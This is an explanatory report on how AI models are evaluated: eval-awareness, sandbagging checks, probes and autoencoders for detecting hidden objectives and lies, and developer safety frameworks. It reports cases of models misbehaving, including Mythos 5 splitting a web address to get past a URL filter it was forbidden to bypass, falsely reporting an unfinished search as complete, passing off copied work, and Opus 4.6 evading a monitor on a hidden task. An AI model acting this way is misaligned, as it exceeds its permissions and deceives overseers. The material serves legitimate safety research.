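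A model's behaviour also varies with what it thinks the test is for. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) gave Qwen3-32B 55 harmful requests, 500 times each. The model complied 57.3% of the time when it wrote that someone was testing its ability, for example to follow instructions, and 25.2% of the time when it thought someone was testing its limits. They also inserted such thoughts into the model's reasoning, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction of the effect, so the correlation is the safer finding. Steering the model away from awareness changed how common each kind of thought was. Among the runs that still mentioned a test, the share about ability fell from 28.9% to 18.7% and the share about limits from 43.9% to 37.7%, with wide margins of error. Cutting awareness by half through steering could therefore change behaviour in quite different ways,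 depending on which thoughts remain.

Nayan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their open models. They compared measures of whether a model detects tests, whether its behaviour shifts, and whether researchers can control that shift, and only 1 of 15 correlations was statistically significant. Models that detected tests better also tended to change their behaviour more depending on how a request was framed, but otherwise a model's score on one measure was of little use in predicting its scores on the others.

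Test awareness does not always make a model look safer. When Nayan and colleagues told models that a harmful request was hypothetical, one mid-sized model became 30 percentage points more likely to comply. A model that treats a test as fictional may therefore behave worse in it than it would in real use. Telling models that a situation was real lowered average compliance by 5.8 points, and telling them that a grader would assess the answer lowered it by 4.8. Both cues reduced compliance, contrary to the assumption that "real" and "test" push behaviour in opposite directions.

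### Looking for sandbagging

Anthropic checked Opus 4.6 for sandbagging in several ways. Its testers used a helpful-only version of the model. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from dangerous-capability evaluations, and people reviewed the suspicious ones. They found no explicit sandbagging, but the transcript review can detect only sandbagging that leaves traces in the text.

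To check whether the model was silently hiding abilities, Anthropic compared versions from different stages of training. An ability that appears and then fades could be a sign that the model has started to hide it. Anthropic flagged a task if a fairly poor score for an earlier version (the 30th percentile across repeated trials) was still higher than a fairly good score for a later one (the 70th percentile). It flagged 8 of about 200 tasks. Three were weapons-related question tasks that the later versions refused but the helpful-only version answered well. Two were nearly saturated AI research tasks, and one was a hacking task that the model handled badly only in short contexts. The remaining two were weapons-related tasks on which scores fell without many refusals. Anthropic did not clearly understand why, but suspected harmless variation.

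This comparison can detect only sandbagging that begins partway through training. A model that always held back would show no drop, and one that was improving quickly could hold back a little and still score higher each time. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks could easily miss subtle sandbagging. It considers consistent sandbagging unlikely in current models because they would probably mention it at some point, but the fall in stated awareness has weakened that argument.

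Anthropic also steered Opus 4.6 away from awareness of being tested and from refusal while it answered biology questions. Its scores didn't change significantly, although they should have risen if the model had been holding back because it recognised a test. But the questions came from a multiple-choice benchmark, not from one of the evaluations used to decide which safeguards a model gets, and the blackmail experiment had shown that steering leaves much of the unstated awareness in place.

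### Which conclusions survive?

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the gap between how often a behaviour occurs under test-like conditions, P<sub>T</sub>, and how often it occurs under conditions like real use, P<sub>D</sub>:

ED = P<sub>T</sub> − P<sub>D</sub>

In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims that it will scheme in at most 10% of real cases. If other evidence suggests that the model schemes 20 percentage points less often in tests than in real use (a differential of −20 points), the real rate is 25% and the claim is false, even though the test seemed to support it. An average over both settings can't reveal this gap, because a model that always misbehaves in one and never in the other has the same average as one that misbehaves half the time in both.

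A test can still show that a model *can* do something, whatever the model believed at the time. It is weaker evidence of how often the model does it in normal use. If testers know whether the behaviour is more or less common in tests than in normal use, they can still treat the test result as a ceiling or a floor, respectively. Claims that a bad behaviour stays below some limit are weakest when the model could suppress that behaviour during tests, as it could with deception or sandbagging.

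Sometimes nobody can estimate the gap between how a model behaves in tests and how it behaves in real use, either because testers lack the necessary access or because the situation exists only as a test. For example, no developer has real cases in which its model had the chance to blackmail an executive, so testers have nothing to compare that scenario with.

### Better disguises, and evidence from real use

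The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. UK AISI's paired comparison can measure progress, since a model that couldn't tell a test from real use would pick the right conversation only half the time. Opus 4.6 picked correctly 80% of the time, well above chance. Testers can remove the cues they know about, such as benchmark formatting or three recycled plots, but a model may rely on others they haven't noticed. The most important scenarios are also the hardest to disguise, because a convenient chance to commit a serious crime looks staged however well the emails are written. Even if a test passes as real today, the next model may recognize it.

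Testers could avoid invented scenarios by replaying real traffic, having the new model answer past conversations from users who had agreed to this. The requests are real, but the conversation soon becomes unrealistic because the user's later messages respond to an older model's answers, and the files and websites involved may have changed. Real prompts can also make a model suspect a test. On a public collection of real conversations, Donnelly and colleagues' original Qwen model wrote that it suspected an evaluation in 9.5% of cases, perhaps because some of those users were testing a chatbot's limits. Chances to do serious harm are also so rare in ordinary traffic that a replay may not contain any.

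Developers can apply steering to existing tests, which makes it attractive when a launch date is near. It is best used as a warning that testers should investigate if a model behaves much worse under steering, although the cause may be weaker refusal rather than lost awareness of the test. If the model's behaviour doesn't change, the steering may not have reduced that awareness enough. A version of Feng and colleagues' method that preserves refusal could help testers distinguish weaker refusal from lost awareness, but it recovered only half of the lost refusals even in the model used to develop it.

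Further training is a more promising remedy for sandbagging than disguising the test, because recognizing the test doesn't matter once the model stops underperforming on purpose. Such training often worked on the password-locked models, but it requires correct demonstrations, which testers may not have if the dangerous ability is new. A higher score after training is also ambiguous, because the training may have taught the model a new ability rather than revealed one it already had. Further training does little for propensity tests, because it changes the tendencies that testers want to observe.

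Monitoring real use comes closest to showing how a model behaves when it is not being tested. Anthropic drew on pilot use of Opus 4.6 by its own staff and by outside users who had agreed to share their data, and an evaluator embedded in the company could check such records independently. A pilot can reveal common problems before general release, but the rarest ones will appear only after millions of people have the model. Monitoring can also miss harmful actions. When testers assigned Opus 4.6 a hidden task, it sometimes completed the task without alerting an automated monitor. Staff in a pilot may also spend much of their time trying out the new model, which could look a lot like a test to the model.

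## What does looking inside a model add?

A model with a hidden objective can pass the same tests as a model without one, so Seth and Sankarapu (2026) conclude in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that good behaviour in tests cannot prove that a model has no hidden objective. But if the two models would act differently after release, they must differ somewhere in their weights, and probably in their activations too. A tester who can read the weights and activations has a chance of telling the models apart, and that chance depends on the method and on how much the tester already knows about what to look for.

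### Four methods

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation vector. The simplest way to read one is a linear probe, which relies on a direction *w* that separates the activations from two kinds of text, such as a model's lies and its honest answers. For a new answer of *T* tokens, the probe score is:

s = (1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> (w · h<sub>t</sub>) + b

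Here *h*<sub>t</sub> is the activation vector at token *t*, *b* is a constant, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A simple choice for *w* is the average activation on lies minus the average on honest answers. A high score then means the new activations resemble those from the lies. When a probe fails, it has usually picked up something that merely accompanied the label. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) cites work in which probes often failed when researchers switched from plain statements to negated ones, because the probes had confused negation with lying.

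A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. Single neurons are hard to interpret because a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. An SAE is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + f<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + … + f<sub>n</sub>d<sub>n</sub>

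Researchers call each direction *d* a feature, and nearly all the *f* values are zero for any one token. A person or another AI model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and names it, for example "criticism of government regulation". The output is a list of named features for each token. This list can mislead if a name is wrong or if the dictionary has no feature for the concept the tester needs.

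Steering and activation patching test what causes a model's behavior, while probes and SAEs find correlations. In steering, researchers add a vector *v* to the model's activations *h*, giving *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. The vector is usually the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy some of the activations from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes to match. If copying the activations at a single word changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", the answer depends on information stored there. Both methods can change more than researchers intend, as Feng and colleagues found with neurons that contributed to both test awareness and refusal.

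The last method compares a model before and after a stage of training. Researchers give both versions the same text, subtract one set of activations from the other, and interpret the difference. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which an AI agent using this method inferred the subject of the extra training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. The comparison can't reveal anything that both versions share. It works best after narrow training on one subject, which changes a small part of the model that is fairly easy to interpret, whereas the full training of a frontier model changes much more at once.

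### Who gets the credit for the auditing game?

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test of these methods on a hidden aim, a game run by Anthropic researchers and colleagues. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a secret objective and not to confess it. The objective was to exploit the biases of reward models, the AI systems that score a model's answers during training. The model also exploited biases that had not appeared in its training, so it had learned more than a set of memorised tricks. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

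Seth and Sankarapu count this as a success for interpretability because teams with interpretability tools clearly outperformed "the team denied data access". But that wording suggests the losing team also lacked the training data, in which case the game tested two advantages at once. Training data can be a major clue when researchers have used it to plant the objective, because a team could find the relevant documents with an ordinary text search, without looking at any activations. A fairer comparison would give one team the data but not the activations, and another team the reverse.

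Later work by Anthropic comes close to the second half of that comparison. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that turns activations into readable text. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, describes an activation vector in words, and another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training makes the rebuilt vector as close as possible to the original, which rewards informative descriptions. AI agents with this tool investigated the model from the 2025 game and could find the root of its misbehaviour without its training data. The researchers point out that earlier work had not achieved this.

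This is good evidence that activations alone can expose a planted objective. It also suggests that much of the success in 2025 came from the training data, although a single game with four teams is too small to estimate how much.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. Then they had an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examine every model 16 times with each set of tools. The investigator could chat with the model whichever tools it had, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

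| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes many openings for the model to continue as raw text | Black-box | 58.0% |
| A second AI gets the model to write the user's side of conversations | Black-box | 53.2% |
| A second AI supplies the first words of the model's answers | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

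White-box tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. On models with the stronger kind, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

Steering models towards honesty did harm because they often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on these. In another case, an SAE found features about the input and output formats of programming problems, a strong hint that the model cheated on coding tests, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. So some of the failures were due to the investigator, a small and now rather old model, and a better one might get more out of the same evidence.

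The black-box tools also had an advantage that they might not have with a real hidden aim. When a model continues raw text or writes the user's lines, it tends to produce material like its training data. One model praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it but treated other people normally. When made to write the user's lines, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the investigator the idea of testing how the model treated them. An aim that emerged without anyone planning it would have no document or set of examples describing it, so these tools would have less to recover.

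### Lie detectors and unfamiliar lies

If a tester could detect lies from a model's activations, asking the model about its aims would be enough. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) made this look achievable. Its probe had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on realistic cases of concealment. AUROC is the chance that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer, so a perfect detector would reach 1. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

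In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe at Britain's AI Security Institute. It is trained on simple factual statements that the model completes after being told either to be honest or to deceive. The probe scores each token of a new answer, and the answer counts as a lie if the average score exceeds a threshold. The threshold should be set so that only 1% of ordinary answers exceed it. The released code had instead set it from individual token scores pooled across all the answers, which gives long answers more weight. Correcting this lowered the detection rate in a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

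The correction doesn't affect the AUROC, which measures only how well the scores rank answers and doesn't depend on a threshold. But anyone monitoring a model has to set one. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are lies. At the corrected rate, the probe would catch about 73 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so roughly one flag in fifteen would be a lie. The probe would be useful for choosing transcripts for people to read, but a flag alone would be poor evidence that the model had lied.

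Lie detectors show a more serious weakness when they are tested on a different kind of lie. Most tests use models that lie because a prompt tells them to, but the dangerous case is a model that has learned to lie in training. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models to keep secrets. One of them treats every user as a woman. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb, but it denies knowing the user's gender if asked. They compared how well detectors worked on these models and on prompted lies. Balanced accuracy in this table is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5.

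| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 deception probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| A new probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| A classifier that uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

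Although the 2025 probe still scored a trained lie above an honest answer three times out of four, its yes-or-no classifications were barely better than guessing. The scores retained some information about lying, but the threshold, which was set on ordinary conversations, was wrong for these models. Choosing a better threshold would require labelled lies from the model under investigation, and a tester who had those would have little need for the probe.

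The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt, rather than training, to make a model keep the gender secret, the 2025 probe still did no better than chance. This kind of lie was apparently too unlike the false factual statements it had learned from. The "did you lie?" probe did well on the prompted version, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so training the model to keep the secret probably weakened that probe.

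An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning scored highest on the models trained to lie, at 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the secret, which gave the judge a large advantage. The judge would lose this advantage if a model's reasoning didn't reveal the secret.

Across 31 open models of very different sizes, all the detectors worked better on more capable models, at least for prompted lies. Larger models may represent honesty in a form that is easier to read. Nobody has yet shown that detection also improves with capability for lies a model learns in training.

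### Activations in the system cards

Developers already use these methods on frontier models before release. According to its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic ran probes for dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and test awareness on every transcript during most of the later stages of training. An automated pipeline filtered the transcripts with the highest scores, and people read the most worrying ones. Anthropic fixed some training problems it found this way but never used the probe scores directly as a training signal. That was sensible, because a model rewarded for low scores might learn to misbehave in ways the probes couldn't detect.

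In a simulated audit, Mythos 5 needed figures from a public website, but its instructions forbade direct internet access and a filter blocked its first attempt. The model wrote in its visible reasoning that it was only checking whether the network was reachable. It then split the web address into fragments so the filter would not recognise it. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder described the activations on those fragments as a "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". Anthropic concludes from this and similar cases that Mythos 5 sometimes registers an action as off-limits while taking it.

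The activations revealed more than the visible reasoning did, but they may reflect what the code does rather than why the model wrote it. Any competent programmer would recognise a web address cut into pieces as a trick for getting past a filter, and the model may simply have recognised it too. Similar activations before the model wrote the code would be better evidence of a plan, and a change in its behaviour after researchers suppressed them would be better still. A careful reader could have caught the violation from the command alone, so the activations are mainly useful for judging whether it was an innocent mistake.

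Internal evidence seems more valuable when the text gives no hint. In another transcript, Mythos 5 was supposed to search a collection of papers exhaustively but stopped after one search and reported that nothing relevant existed. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned an exhausted token budget, although the model had 2.43 million tokens left. Anthropic suggests that a mistaken association with running out of tokens contributed to the early stop. That gives developers something specific to fix, which a laziness score would not.

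A probe can also flag a real problem other than the one it is named for. An Anthropic probe trained to detect boredom flagged a transcript in which the model copied from a reference solution it had found in the files, then presented the result as ordinary engineering work. The flag was useful, but someone who relied on the probe's name would have looked for boredom instead of copying.

Anthropic investigated most thoroughly what it calls grader awareness, meaning internal signs that the model expects its work to be scored. The autoencoder often found these signs in certain coding exercises, and probes built from contrasting prompts gave broadly similar results. When Anthropic steered the model away from grader awareness, the model less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, drew attention to its own good conduct or declared that it had followed instructions. Its scores from the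 graders also fell. This is evidence that grader awareness helped cause these behaviours, although the effects were mostly stylistic. It wasn't the only cause, because the habits also became rarer when Anthropic rewrote the exercises to look more like real use, while grader awareness fell only modestly. These results came from a somewhat different version of Mythos 5, so the released model may behave a little differently.

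### Do sparse autoencoders earn their keep?

For several years, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were the main hope for breaking a model down into understandable parts, but they have since done poorly in practical comparisons. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examines one such comparison, sparse probing, in which researchers train a classifier on a few SAE features instead of the raw activations. Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which SAEs did worse than linear probes on practical tasks, one in which they did worse than a random baseline, and evidence that steering with SAE features is fragile.

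SAEs unsurprisingly do worse than probes in this comparison. A probe learns from labels for the exact property that the test measures, while an SAE compresses everything in the activations without being tailored to any particular property, and loses some information.

Google DeepMind has responded by moving from trying to reverse-engineer whole models towards what its researchers call pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing methods by how much they help with a concrete task. Seth and Sankarapu treat this as part of a retreat from verification. That seems too gloomy, because their own list of evidence for evaluators to collect, which does not include SAEs, consists of linear probes, activation patching and comparisons before and after training. These are the kind of simple tools a pragmatic researcher would pick.

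Defenders of SAEs reply that a probe can find only what somebody has thought to look for, so a tester with no labels or hypothesis needs a tool that suggests a hypothesis. In *AuditBench*, for example, one model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE, which brought up features about AI governance and criticism of government. This supports the argument for discovery, but only weakly supports using SAEs in particular, since activation oracles led to success in 14 attempts and two of the black-box tools in 15. Over the whole benchmark, SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

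Anthropic's work on grader awareness supports the same conclusion. Its researchers could not measure grader awareness with SAEs, although probes and text descriptions both detected it. They suspect that the dictionary lacked the right features, or that their method of naming features was inadequate, because "somebody will grade this" combines simpler ideas. For now, SAEs seem to be one of several sources of hypotheses, and usually not the best one.

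The doubts extend beyond SAEs. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible, and concede that much of the field does badly by this standard. Many studies use small models and simplified tasks, and don't compare interpretability methods with easier alternatives. In one benchmark that did, prompting and further training often controlled a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did.

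They still think the field is worth pursuing, because ordinary tests detect failures without explaining them. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Text descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it persistently treated the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. A behavioural test could have counted the Russian answers, but it would not have pointed to the cause so directly.

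### There is no answer key

Researchers need examples of lies to measure how well a lie detector works. A model's lie is usually defined as a false statement that the model believes to be false, but nobody can observe a model's beliefs. If training makes a model claim that the sky is green, the claim is a lie only if the model still represents the sky as blue. The model may instead have come to represent the sky as green, or have learned to produce the sentence as a reflex.

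Researchers have to prove what a model believes before they can test a lie detector on it, and proving this is itself a kind of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues call this circular. Test sets can contain only lies that some method has already exposed, so measured accuracy probably overstates how well detectors work on lies that nobody can expose yet, which are the cases that matter most.

Mislabelled examples can also make a good detector look bad. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open models that researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. *AuditBench*, which introduced one of the seven, reports that its models often confessed before they were trained not to, and suggests that they were therefore aware of their hidden behaviours. But when Cooney and colleagues questioned the original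 Llama model, which had not been trained to have these behaviours, it falsely confessed to four of them 17.5% to 20% of the time. A confession from a Llama model is therefore weak evidence that it is aware of a hidden behaviour.

Text descriptions of activations face the same difficulty, and their fluency makes it easy to forget. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tests them on Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. A natural language autoencoder is first trained on another model's guesses about what the activations contain, and in this test Claude supplied deliberately false guesses. After the full training, 99.3% of the tool's claims about the text were implausible, but it still captured 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for a tool that started from genuine guesses. A description can therefore be almost entirely wrong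 and still contain enough information to rebuild much of the activations.

Even for the normally trained tool, only 7.6% of claims were plausible. Anthropic's version for Opus 4.6 does much better but is far from reliable. According to the post, 64% of its claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of those about people and other entities and 24% of those about details.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their tool's descriptions contain invented details. They advise users to look for themes, give more weight to claims that recur on neighbouring tokens, and confirm anything important by another method. They also ran a causal test. When Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet about a carrot, a description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted the difference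 back into activations and steered the model with it. This worked about half the time, and the most common new rhymes were "mouse" and "house". The description had evidently captured something that the model used, though perhaps not all of it.

The critical post also reports an encouraging result. When the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" was added to every one of Claude's guesses, training soon removed it. Training seems to remove irrelevant nonsense that takes up space in the description, though it can leave nonsense that happens to correlate with the text.

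### From a signal to a safety claim

A probe score or a text description can be good evidence that a signal is present if a second method agrees and the score doesn't just reflect the topic or the wording. Steering and patching can sometimes show that the signal also affects what the model does. Both kinds of evidence are most useful for deciding which transcripts to read and which training data to check. For this purpose, a detector that responds to misbehaviour in general is nearly as useful as one that responds specifically to lies.

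Claiming that a model has no hidden objective requires much more evidence. A probe covers only concerns chosen in advance, and an SAE covers only the features in its dictionary. Anthropic's text tool reads one layer of Opus 4.6 and accounts for about 61% of the variation there, so a hidden mechanism could lie in the remaining 39% or in another layer. None of these tools has a known miss rate for previously unseen mechanisms.

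Cooney and colleagues set out what a developer would need to claim, for example, that there is less than a 5% chance that a model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of the company's control. Researchers would have to measure how often the detector misses lies from models trained to beat it, and show that this training was at least as demanding as whatever might teach a frontier model to deceive. They would also have to rule out that a model makes its lies easy to catch while they test the detector and hides them better afterwards. In Cooney and colleagues' own experiments, the detectors did badly even though no model had been trained against them.

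They conclude that current methods are far from supporting high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs. A developer that finds no suspicious activations can report which signals it searched for and how often its tools caught planted examples, but it can't yet turn those results into a probability that the model is hiding nothing.

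## How do developers turn test results into decisions?

A developer with a suspicious probe score and a saturated benchmark still has to decide whether to release its model. Company safety frameworks are supposed to settle part of this decision before anyone knows the scores, when adopting a strict rule requires no sacrifice.

A developer's safety framework links a risk to a capability threshold, a required safeguard and a decision-maker. Suppose the risk is that a model breaks into well-defended companies on its own. The threshold is the level of skill at which this becomes plausible. The safeguard might be restricted access with monitoring, and the decision-maker determines whether a model has reached the threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. Dangerous-capability evaluations provide evidence about whether a model has reached the threshold, and red-teaming provides evidence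 about whether the safeguard works, but neither can establish where the threshold should be.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all follow this pattern, but they have promised different things:

| Framework | What triggers action | What the company has undertaken to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Thresholds that include help with chemical and biological weapons and a sharp acceleration of AI research | Publish regular Risk Reports, and publish safety goals and grade itself against them |
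| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and already during development for a Critical one |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) | "Critical capability levels" in areas such as weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research | Review a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a relevant level |

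The word "critical" can confuse readers who compare these documents. OpenAI uses it for the higher of its two levels, while Google DeepMind uses it for all its thresholds.

All three companies decide for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. Under the 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

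Anthropic supplements its main policy with a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complains that it has no binding provisions on internal deployments (Anthropic's own use of its models). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends both documents as necessary for flexibility, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the exchange on thezvi.

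### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, made a much stronger promise to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0 removed that promise, as TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world doesn't become safer when one company pauses while the rest of the industry carries on.

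Kaplan's argument is reasonable as far as it goes. If several competitors are only weeks behind, a pause by the leader mostly changes which developer is first. But a promise to pause matters only when a developer has strong reasons not to, and those reasons are strongest when competitors are close. Kaplan's reason for dropping the pledge therefore applies in the same situation where outsiders would have relied on it. TechTrenches points out that Anthropic's valuation rose from about $4 billion to $380 billion between the two versions, but concedes that the dates don't prove a connection.

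A company can still hold a model back without a pledge. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. Until then, it offered them to a limited set of partners for defensive work. In his reply to Calvin, which thezvi reprints, Amodei estimates that Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by waiting. The delay is good evidence that the company will accept some commercial losses for safety, but weaker evidence about what it would do next time, because nothing obliged it to wait.

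### How a safety case works

A capability threshold marks the point at which a model might be dangerous. A safety case is an argument that the model is nevertheless safe enough for a particular use. It is divided into claims, with evidence for each. Anthropic makes such arguments in its Risk Reports. The second regular one appeared on 14 August 2026 and covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It has 186 pages on misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

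The misalignment part argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. It has eight numbered claims, and Anthropic's November card for Mythos 5.2 goes through them again and describes what has changed. thezvi summarises the update:

| Claim in the August case | Change with Mythos 5.2 | Dependence on tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1, which depends on limits to a model's ability to act covertly | The model is better at acting covertly, though Anthropic thinks not by enough to defeat the claim | Direct, because someone has to measure that ability |
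| Claims 3 and 4 | One supporting argument for each (3.4 and 4.4) is weaker because the model is more capable | Partial, because each claim also has other support |
| Claims 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8 | Anthropic treats them as unchanged | New capability results did not affect them |

A claim that is unaffected by capability results may still depend on other tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, which numbers its claims differently, provides an example. Its first claim is about prior expectations and draws on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned model. These are mostly reasons to expect a well-behaved model before anyone tests it. The second claim rests on the alignment assessment, the propensity tests and related investigations done before release. If a model behaves well only because it recognises those tests,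 the second claim loses most of its support, but the first is unaffected.

Anthropic accepts that claims 3 and 4 are weaker but calls its conclusions overdetermined, meaning the remaining arguments would be enough without the damaged ones. How reassuring this is depends on whether the arguments could fail together. If two arguments are independent and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 1% chance that both are wrong. If the same hidden problem would defeat both, that chance is 10%. Test awareness could be such a problem, because it could distort both a propensity test and a measurement of covert ability.

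Updating an old case is efficient when new models appear every few weeks. Mowshowitz likes the format but worries that Anthropic will dismiss each small change and keep relying on an argument that is no longer credible. The ratings have changed, though. Anthropic called the risk from misalignment "very low" in February and then, in its report on Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic also said in that report that it would have to speed up work on mitigations to keep risks low. By August the rating was "low".

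No test of a model could have found the most serious problem in the August report. Anthropic has classifiers that are supposed to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but The Next Web reports that they did not run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. These chats would have lacked that protection however well the classifiers had done in red-teaming. A safety case that relies on a safeguard therefore also needs evidence from operating records that the safeguard is switched on. Anthropic changed its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after discovering the gap, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

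### Has AI doubled the pace of research at Anthropic?

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up the development of better AI, because dangerous abilities could then appear faster than the company can prepare for them. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reports that the 2025 policy called for new security protections if a model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's job or sped up AI development too much. Under the current policy, the company must act if it observes or expects a speedup equivalent to doubling the baseline pace of progress.

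Anthropic's evidence that it was below this threshold had been thin for some time. Its February report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because its tests of research skill were saturated. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how poorly calibrated people's answers to such surveys are. Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating all of it.

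In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of its research progress would take a boost to staff productivity about ten times larger than the one it had observed from AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. If staff really were four times as productive, Anthropic's estimate would imply that they need to be around 40 times as productive to double progress, but Redwood thinks a 40-fold acceleration of labour would much more than double it. By August, Anthropic's position was that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

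A more direct method is to measure how quickly the models themselves improve. Anthropic combines results from hundreds of benchmarks into a single score for each model, which it calls the AECI, its version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes on the method, explains that Anthropic then fits two straight lines to its scores over time, one before a chosen date and one after. The acceleration is the ratio of their slopes:

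R = (points gained per year after the break) / (points gained per year before it)

If scores rose by 10 points a year before the break and 19 points a year after it, R would be 1.9. The result is sensitive to which models are included, because only a few come after the break. It also depends on whether a change of slope is the right description. Anthropic had earlier described the improvement with Mythos as a one-time jump, but said in the Mythos 5.2 card that a change of slope now fits better.

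METR made its own estimate after working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It had access to internal benchmark scores, data on training and about 15 staff interviews, and it published its findings on 5 November. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the report at length. These are the main figures in the dispute:

| Acceleration | Whose estimate | Basis |
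|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | Anthropic | Opus 5.5 system card |
| About 1.7 times | Anthropic | Haiku 5.5 system card |
| 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR | AECI scores since October 2025, with newer unreleased models |
| About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) | METR | Overall judgement of progress on well-specified tasks |
| 1.88 times (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28) | Anthropic | Mythos 5.2 system card |

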